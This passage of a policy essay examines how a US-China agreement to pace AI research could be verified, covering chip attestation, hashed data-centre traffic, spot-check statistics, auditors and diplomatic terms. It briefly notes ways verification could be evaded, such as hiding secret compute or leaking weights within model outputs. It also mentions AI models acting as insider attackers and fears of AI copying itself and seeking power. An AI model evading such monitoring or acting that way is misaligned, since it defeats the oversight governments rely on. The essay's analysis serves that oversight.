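Chips could do some of this checking. A chip can contain a secret key that its owner cannot read or copy. When a program starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with the key. An inspector with a list of approved fingerprints can then confirm that the chip is running an approved program or model without seeing the model's weights. The AI Frontiers article *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* compares such mechanisms to the Secure Enclave, the protected part of an iPhone's processor. Nvidia's AI chips already have a limited version, and IFP thinks chipmakers could improve it greatly. Congress is considering a related measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require AI chips to confirm their location so that smuggled ones are easier to notice.

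For an agreement with China, the main problem is who makes the chip. Chinese officials would have to believe that an American chip reports accurately and sends nothing else to Washington, and American officials would have to believe the same of a Huawei chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A software update also can't repair a flaw built into a chip.

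### Re-running a random sample

Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a method in which neither country has to trust a chip that the other made. Like the inspectors at Votkinsk, it watches the gate:

1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world calculate a fingerprint, called a hash, of everything that goes in or out. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
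2. The inspector receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data. Optical splitters divide the light in the fibre, so each side can watch the same signal with its own equipment and confirm that the device is sending nothing else.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a separate cluster that both sides trust.
4. That cluster repeats the declared work and checks that the result is the same. The inspector learns whether it matched, without seeing the work.

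Training runs need a slightly different procedure, which Yonadav Shavit described in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer saves copies of the model's weights during training. The checker starts from one copy, repeats a short stretch of training with the declared data, and sees whether the result matches the next copy. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

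IFP compares these spot checks to tax audits, which deter cheating although nobody examines every receipt. If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a laboratory is allowed to use 5% of its compute for capabilities research but secretly uses 10% and labels the extra work as customer service. If each record covers the same amount of compute, 5% of the laboratory's records are false. Checking one record at random therefore has a 5% chance of finding the violation. With 59 checks, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%.

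| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 29 | 44 |
| **5%** | 59 | 90 |
| **1%** | 299 | 459 |
| **0.1%** | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Sampling suits very large sites because the number of checks needed does not depend on the number of records. A data centre with a billion records needs no more checks than one with a million. The speed of detection also matters, because a cheater gains more the longer it goes uncaught. In the same example, 14 checks a month would have a 51% chance of finding the violation in the first month and a 94% chance within four months.

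The formula assumes that a check never makes a mistake, but AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, because they don't always add numbers in the same order. If one honest record in 1,000 failed its check for this reason, 299 checks would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Two governments that distrust each other would need a procedure for repeating a failed check before either made an accusation. Cankaya and colleagues note that using the same chips, software and grouping of requests can already reproduce results exactly. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that reportedly does this for a large model with little loss of speed, so Chinese developers have already built part of what such checks would need.

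Sampling also finds only false records, and a cheater might leave work out of the records altogether. Hashing all the traffic helps because an unexplained message would stand out, but it does not reveal a secret computation whose results stay inside the building, such as training a model and using it there. Cankaya and colleagues expect to need further monitoring between the chips to detect this. Their system also fails if the data centre has any unmonitored link to the outside. They consider the most important weakness to fix to be that information could leak out hidden within ordinary model outputs. They estimate that in the worst case, someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a very large data centre this way in under three days.

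Nobody has built the full system yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and they think the design could work for data centres with more than 100,000 chips. Storing the data would cost very little compared with the data centre itself. Amodo is building a pilot that re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs another test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results even when they are bad.

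### Proofs that reveal only the answer

Cryptography could in principle remove the need for a trusted cluster. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could publish a hash of a model that had passed its safety tests, and later prove that a particular answer came from that model without revealing the weights. The inspector would need to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

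Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data (*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on the website of Tsinghua University's security studies centre in Beijing). IFP agrees that such proofs exist but calls their overhead "unacceptably high", without giving a figure. The two views are compatible, because a method that works for a small computation can be impractical for a frontier model. Prizes might speed up progress. ZPrize, an industry competition, paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average gains ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, with one category reaching 150-fold.

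Even a fast proof would show only that a declared computation took place. To rule out undeclared computations, inspectors would still need to know how many chips the developer has and account for how each one's time was used.

IFP also describes AI inspectors, trusted AI systems that would read a laboratory's confidential records, answer a question such as whether the laboratory had broken the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. They could settle questions that meters and hashes cannot, including whether an AI agent was doing frontier research or fixing a billing system. But a laboratory might write its records to manipulate the inspector, and IFP expects a constant contest between the two. The countries would also have to agree on whose AI system to use. An open-weight model that both countries had examined might be acceptable, but it would be weaker than the models it was inspecting.

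### What could an agreement rely on today?

IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification and says that none of the methods is mature. If governments wanted a reliable agreement now, they would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. IFP warns that without better tools, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, reaches the same conclusion and adds that verification tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on.

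A shutdown, at least, is easy to check. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all the chips are in monitored buildings, an operator can cut the power to each building from a single point, and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. But this would also cut off AI services that more than a billion people use, so a country would agree to it only in an emergency. Immature verification tools therefore limit an agreement in much the same way as in 1963, because governments can verify a crude halt on known chips but can't yet verify a detailed limit on research.

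*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more hopeful about the near future. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it found that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes, much like the system of Cankaya and colleagues, combines simple, single-purpose devices in each data centre with another data centre that both countries have verified. The estimate of a few years seems reasonable for known data centres, because most of the components exist. But that may be too long if AI research becomes largely automated in 2027 or 2028, and a year after the report, little of the work had reached the pilot stage.

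### Equipment that checks can also let attackers in

Verification can also make a data centre less secure. Every meter, network device and visiting inspector gives an attacker another possible way in, and a rival could learn from inspections where the most important chips are and how their owner protects them. IFP notes that the attacker could also be an insider, such as an AI model running in the data centre. A government that wants to protect its lead by securing model weights therefore has a reason to resist the equipment that would let it prove its restraint.

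IFP proposes building two separate facilities. One would be a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify, to show that verification methods work together at a reasonable cost. The other would be a highly secure government cluster for the most sensitive models, with only as much verification as its security allowed. IFP adds that verification equipment would not necessarily make existing commercial data centres less secure, since they are already far from the strictest security level.

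Separation works well for testing but less well for an agreement, because the most secure cluster would probably hold the most capable models, which a foreign government would most want to check. The two countries might settle for monitoring such a cluster from its perimeter. Inspectors could count the chips as they arrived and measure the cluster's electricity use, and the agreement could keep the cluster too small to train a frontier model. The inspectors would then know that the facility could not do much forbidden research, even if they never learned what it did.

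Before relying on these methods, the United States would need to know how easily a skilled opponent could defeat them. IFP wants government and industry to form a consortium that would provide test hardware, possibly costing tens of millions of dollars, and run a competition. Each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements, such as a promise to run only inference. The organisers would pay teams for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP admits that no competition could match the effort of a national intelligence service.

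Such tests also carry a risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that verification research could guide evaders, which is a reason to fix serious weaknesses before publishing them. But secrecy could make the other country suspicious, and IFP concedes that foreign governments may trust tools less if the US government helped develop them. Chinese engineers could help attack the prototypes, since verification is one of the easier subjects for rivals to study together. Beijing would then have more reason to trust the equipment that survived.

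### The auditors entering American laboratories

While the technical tools develop, outside auditors are beginning to work inside American AI companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

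Two of the companies had already started. In October, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

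Unlike meters, resident auditors can ask researchers what a project is for, compare the answer with the records, and notice when a company changes its plans. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends protecting whistleblowers and warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside checks. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce a domestic limit on compute if the penalties for cheating were harsh, though it would prefer to have auditors as well.

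Today's auditors could not verify an international agreement by themselves. Their agreements are voluntary, the companies choose the auditors, and Beijing could not tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or a violation. Washington would be just as reluctant to trust an auditor chosen by a Chinese lab. Exchanging auditors would address the mistrust, but a Chinese auditor with an employee's access to Anthropic would learn the secrets the arrangement is supposed to protect.

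The work of checking could be divided as it is in nuclear inspection. Under the safeguards that support the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks those accounts with independent measurements. Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, went further in 1991 and set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites.

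An AI agreement could work similarly. American auditors would keep accounts of how each US laboratory used its compute, and Chinese auditors would do the same in China. Each government would receive the hashes behind the other's accounts and choose a random sample for a jointly trusted cluster to re-run. Foreign inspectors would never read a laboratory's records, and an auditor who helped a company cheat would risk being caught. This would require an agreed list of data centres and a cluster that both sides trusted, and neither exists. But the auditors arriving under the Accord could start keeping such accounts now, and Washington could use them to check a domestic limit even if China never joined.

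## On what terms might China agree?

Good verification would make a pacing arrangement safer for China to join, but it would not give China a reason to want one. Although China has not published terms for slowing AI development, its president, state media and scholars have made fairly clear what they fear from AI and what they resent in American policy. Some of their statements amount to conditions.

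### Xi's speech and two conditions for talks

The most authoritative Chinese statement is Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same passage he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Beijing usually uses for export controls. He didn't mention slowing down, and he wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability".

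On 30 August Chinese state television set out two conditions for the talks planned for September, using Yuyuantantian, a social media account that officials often use to signal policy, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The first was that the two countries jointly distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that Washington prove its rules bind American companies before it asks China to restrict models or disclose risks. The post singled out Anthropic for investigation, disclosure and third-party audits.

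Meeting the second condition would barely reduce the US lead, and many Americans want the same things. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met it already, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That assessment is generous, but Washington could meet most of the condition by publishing its secret framework for testing models and making the audits under the White House Accord compulsory.

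The first condition is harder to meet because it would give Beijing a say in which American restrictions are legitimate. The two governments could probably agree that a model that can break into banks is a security threat. They would be unlikely to agree about chips, which Washington restricts for security reasons and Beijing sees as a trade issue. Automated AI research would be even harder to classify, because the same work can make a company more competitive and its models harder to control.

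### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

The Chinese have many definitions of "loss of control", according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom the Center for American Progress cites. Official documents sometimes use the term much as the signers of the July statement would. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024, for example, warned that AI systems might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. Officials also worry about losing control of what people do with AI, such as spreading rumours or committing fraud. "Secure and controllable", the phrase Xi used in July, has long described technology that no foreign supplier can cut off or tamper with.

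The American and Chinese presidents could sign a statement against loss of control of AI with different dangers in mind. If a Chinese chatbot obeyed its developer perfectly but ran on rented American chips and helped its users spread rumours, an American safety researcher would say it was under control. A Chinese official might disagree, both because of the chips and because of the rumours. Only the danger of AI escaping its developers gives the two presidents a strong reason to pace. Chinese and American experts have already worked on clarifying terms like "loss of control" in unofficial talks. A participant writing for CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found that many experts on both sides share similar concerns.

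The Communist Party also has a selfish reason to care about uncontrollable AI, since nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The Center for American Progress thinks the party probably believes that it has its own companies under control and that American laboratories are the greatest danger because they rush out models under pressure from investors. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials also fear that someone could use Anthropic's Mythos against their country.

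This gives Beijing a reason to want the United States to slow down, but a weaker reason to slow down itself. If most of the danger comes from American laboratories, American pacing alone would give China most of the safety benefit. Beijing would have more reason to join if it saw evidence of the same problems in Chinese models, or if Washington refused to pace unless China did too.

### Chinese scholars on American motives

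Experts quoted in state media mostly question Americans' motives for wanting to slow down. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics suspects that Anthropic wants protection from Chinese open-source competitors, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), a summary of a Global Times report. In comments published by East View Press, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University describes American lobbying campaigns against Chinese AI as a tool for "decoupling" the two economies. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called Anthropic's May paper on tighter controls, released on the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, "inexplicably ill-timed".

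State media choose their experts, so these comments are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese scholars think. Another writer for Tsinghua University's CISS faults Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. The writer also faults Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda, which has left the Americans to propose many of the topics.

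### Open-weight models and the October draft

China's strategy abroad depends heavily on open-weight models. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that Chinese models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms: Chinese companies give the weights away, sell the technology around them, and benefit when customers come to depend on it.

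Some Chinese engineers also believe in open weights on principle. In a blog post that went viral in September, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that everyone should get the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would carry on without him. The American signers of the July statement wanted a joint arrangement for much the same reason.

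A rule against publishing dangerous weights would burden China more than the United States, because leading US companies mostly keep their weights secret. The rule would have to apply before publication, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Some experts took Xi's remarks on control as a hint that Beijing might accept such restrictions.

Three months after the speech, Beijing began preparing a legal way to impose them. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public in papers or open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for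 open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported in October that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft doesn't limit research, so it is not a step towards pacing. But if Beijing ever promised to hold back a dangerous open-weight model, it could use the licensing system to do so. It could also use the system to keep valuable methods from American companies, much as Washington keeps chips from Chinese ones.

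### Goldstein and Salib's bargain

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have made the most direct proposal for getting China to agree. Their *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and concludes that Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to obtain a mutual deal. They had already argued for international collaboration in March 2025, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*.

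The United States could restrict China's AI industry most directly by cutting off chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud access, and it could threaten other trade as well. Under a bargain, China would limit its frontier research and let others verify this. In return, it would escape the restrictions, see American laboratories slow down too, and keep a chance of catching up eventually. The United States would give up some speed and the hope of a permanent lead, but it would gain years of safer development, compared with the one year that pacing alone might provide.

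In the two-player game, the threat of trade restrictions could keep China in a pacing agreement. Without the threat, China will cheat if it values winning at 20, because racing alone brings it 0 and pacing brings it −5. If cheating would trigger restrictions that lower China's payoff by 10, racing alone brings −10 and China does better by keeping the agreement. But if Washington restricts trade whether or not China paces, pacing brings −15 and racing alone brings −10, so China will cheat. The threat therefore works only if China believes it can avoid the restrictions by keeping the agreement.

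### Is the threat credible?

Washington can hurt Chinese AI. Rhodium Group estimates that America's compute lead in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1 if Washington enforced controls on smuggling and remote access and withdrew licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. Washington is also sometimes willing to act when the timing is diplomatically awkward. According to Rhodium, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule on overseas data centres, which came out days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

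Over a longer period, the administration has been much less steady. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that it let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue, then cleared sales of the more powerful H200 in December. That month it also paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* attributes the pause to officials' fear of upsetting a trade deal. According to Fudan University, after the May 2026 summit Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had announced some chip sales to China, then said it would be "dumb" to sell technology that China could copy and use to leapfrog America.

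China can also disrupt American industry by restricting exports of rare earths. When Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% in April 2025, Beijing began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth metals and the magnets made from them. Some carmakers soon ran short, and in May the two governments cut most of the new tariffs. In October China announced much broader controls on rare earths, and within weeks each side had suspended its latest measures for a year. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* lists access to Chinese minerals and magnets among the Trump administration's immediate problems and warns that the administration's repeated 90-day tariff pauses were losing credibility as leverage. Rhodium expects fear of retaliation to help keep Washington from fully committing to tight controls of its own.

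A threat to cut off compute is therefore more believable than a threat of broad tariffs. Tariffs hurt American buyers too, whereas restricting compute lengthens the US lead, so Washington has a reason to carry out the threat. For the same reason, Chinese officials may doubt that the restrictions would ever end. The November rule was not a penalty for refusing to pace, and many of its supporters would want to keep it even if China agreed to pace. To make the bargain work, Washington would have to name the restrictions it would lift, and probably lift some of them early.

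China's hold over rare earths could help sustain an agreement. If American laboratories broke the limits, China could withhold rare-earth magnets, just as the US could withhold chips if China cheated. Both penalties will weaken as each country builds its own supply.

### Would a longer lead bring China to the table?

Goldstein and Salib would use pressure on China to get a deal that still gives it a chance to move out of second place. Others would first use that pressure to extend the US lead because, like Anthropic and Bessent, they believe a lead makes Beijing more willing to talk about safety.

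Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, met party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in Beijing. He reports in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that all of them complained about export controls, limits on remote compute and blacklisted companies, in that order, and then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managed risk. Beall recommends a "competition floor" above which the United States would compete without restraint, coordinating with China only on weaponised and runaway AI. A more pessimistic article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) rates China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low, and argues for narrow talks combined with maximum pressure.

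Beall's meetings suggest that the controls hurt, but they don't show that the controls created China's interest in safety. He writes that talks in Geneva in 2024 achieved nothing because Washington had no leverage, but the United States had been restricting chip exports since October 2022. Six months after Geneva, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) takes this modest accord as a model for AI.

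Pressure may also make Beijing less willing to slow down. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, accept that export controls have slowed China but think they only delay its development of very powerful AI. If Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or merge their AI companies into a single national champion. Brundage and Werner believe Beijing could then build a 5- or 10-gigawatt data centre much faster than the United States could. They want Washington to make clear that it doesn't intend to destabilise the Chinese government.

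Hostile language makes agreement harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though the study did not cover political leaders.

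Beall encountered deep suspicion in Beijing. When he remarked that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, his counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." An official who thinks this way will want to know what protects China after it agrees to slow down, and a longer American lead makes that question harder to answer.

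### The Washington Naval Treaty

Japan once accepted an arms limit that kept its navy smaller than those of the United States and Britain. After the First World War, all three countries were building battleships at a cost none of them wanted to bear. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and to scrap many existing ones. The treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted lower limits.

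Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American total and got 60%. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan would settle for the lower figure. But Japan received much in return. Hughes had offered to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction, and the United States could easily have outbuilt Japan without a treaty. The Japanese navy already used about a third of the national budget. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap.

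Most importantly, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. American planners estimated that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every thousand miles it sailed from its base. The Philippines are almost 5,000 nautical miles from Hawaii, so an American fleet with a strength of 5 would arrive with about 2.5, against Japan's 3. Japan was therefore stronger in its own waters, even though the United States kept its lead worldwide.

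The arrangement held for 14 years, though the rivalry moved to cruisers and submarines, whose numbers the 1922 treaty had not limited. Many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a humiliation, and they grew angrier when the London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended limits to smaller warships. A nationalist fatally shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had pushed that treaty through. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, which set the country against its treaty partners. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936.

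Goldstein and Salib's premise fits this history fairly well. Japan accepted a lower ratio as long as it brought security and savings, but the lack of any path to equality gave the treaty's opponents a lasting grievance. Hughes also combined a credible threat to outbuild Japan with a large, visible sacrifice. An American offer to China that contained only the threat would be much weaker than his.

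Most differences between AI and battleships make a deal harder. A battleship took years to build in plain sight, so the 1922 treaty needed no inspectors, whereas AI research can go on inside any large data centre. Scrapping warships also saved money, while a limit on AI research would deprive companies of some future products. Distance also gives countries no protection from software. The nearest equivalent to the promise about Pacific bases might be a promise not to use AI against the other country's nuclear forces or political system. That would be much harder to check than a promise about bases.

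The naval ratio of 5:3 would also be far better for China than the present compute ratio of about 10 to 1. If the United States could use 5 units of compute for frontier research, China could use 3 under the naval ratio, but only half a unit if each country could use the same share of its own compute. By the square-root rule, American research would be about 1.3 times as fast as China's under the naval ratio, compared with 3.2 times under equal shares.

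### What Washington could offer

The concessions proposed so far would each give China something different, and would shrink the US lead by anywhere from almost nothing to most of it.

| Concession | What China would gain | Cost to the US lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict rules for US companies first** | Evidence that safety rules aren't only for China | Almost none |
| **Rented American compute** | More training and inference, as long as Washington allows it | Moderate, and reversible |
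| **Sales of powerful chips** | Compute that it keeps | Large, and irreversible once the chips arrive |
| **A share of the benefits** | Medicines, services and perhaps defensive AI | Small for finished products, larger for access to models |
| **A gap that narrows on a schedule** | A way out of second place | Large, but gradual and known in advance |

Chips are the obvious thing to trade. At a CFR briefing, a speaker called the H200 six times better than the best chip then available to China. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million frontier chips to China. If all the orders were filled and an H200 equalled the average chip already there, China's compute would nearly triple. A US lead of 10 to 1 would then fall to about 3.6 to 1 if American compute stayed the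 same. In practice, the lead would shrink less, because American compute would grow while the chips were being delivered.

Renting compute to China is safer for Washington than selling it chips, because Washington can switch off a cloud service but can't take back a chip. Rhodium modelled strict controls and a policy that would let Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. If China struggles to make its own chips, the American compute lead in 2030 would be 17 to 1 under strict controls and 5 to 1 with renting. If China's chipmakers do well, the lead would be 5 to 1 under strict controls and 3 to 1 with renting. Renting would therefore reduce the American lead most if China struggled to make chips, which is also when China would most need to rent. American providers could also see which customers were using large amounts of compute, which would help to verify compliance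 with a pacing agreement.

But Beijing may not value either offer as highly as Chinese companies do. Rhodium describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant, and rented compute would make China more dependent. Washington has also weakened its position by licensing the H200 in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue, when it might have asked for limits on research instead.

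Sharing the benefits of AI would be a smaller concession. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a share in the peaceful uses of superintelligence, which would barely affect the research race if China received medicines or finished services. Giving China access to models is riskier. Chinese officials have asked why Anthropic won't let them use its systems for normal purposes. A Mythos-class model could help them repair their software, but they could also distill it or use it for cyberattacks. None of these benefits would make up for permanently trailing the US if China had to rely on the US to keep providing them.

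A narrowing gap is the only concession that deals directly with Goldstein and Salib's premise. For example, the two governments could start with a research ratio of 10 to 1 and move to 2 to 1 over ten years. The United States would keep most of its advantage in the early years, when developers know least about controlling their systems, and the shrinking gap would give China a reason to stay that Japan never had. Washington would give up a lead that Brundage and Werner think it can't hold forever, but it would have to trust that ten years is enough to make the technology safe.

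## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Washington has not publicly offered Beijing any bargain of this kind. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Bessent says Trump and Xi also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government has promised to slow its frontier developers.

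### Geneva, Lima and the Beijing summit

The United States and China held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department met officials from the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. There was no second round. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mainly blames the choice of delegates, who were generalists who lacked technical expertise and had no authority over frontier models. Beall blames a lack of American leverage.

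In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their summaries of the meeting. The United States had adopted this policy in 2022 and had been urging China to make the same commitment, so the agreement did not require Washington to change its policy. Neither country can check whether the other keeps it. Before the September agreement, Asia Society still called the Lima understanding the only concrete one on AI between the two countries.

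After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, China listed an AI dialogue among the summit's formal results, but Washington issued no matching statement. Bessent took charge on the American side because the dialogue had grown out of the trade negotiations he was leading. Shortly before the first session, the Center for American Progress noted a report that the two sides would not discuss AI.

### The September agreement in two versions

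Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang on 20 September at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent described this as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

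Li called the talks "not bad", and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as candid, in-depth and constructive. But Beijing did not say whether it accepted the proposal until Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. Each government then published its own version of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

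| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
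| **Channel** | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese versions of the agreement are nearly the same in substance, which is an improvement on May, when only Beijing announced anything. The clearest difference is the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use it. Neither the State Council nor Xinhua's bulletin on the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), did so. Since the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, the channel should cover the same systems in both versions. But most people use the term for AI far beyond human ability, so the two governments would do well to agree on its meaning before anyone has to decide whether an event is an "SI incident".

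Neither passage mentions pacing or loss of control. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the Chinese statement about it gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This went further than the September texts, because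 comparing tests means discussing methods, some of them sensitive. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they talked for an hour and left their disputes over AI chips unresolved. The new American rule on overseas data centres took effect the same day. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but Xinhua's account lists no specific measure on AI. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that he opposed global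 regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account had not included such an agreement. Such a promise would cover much more than the Lima understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

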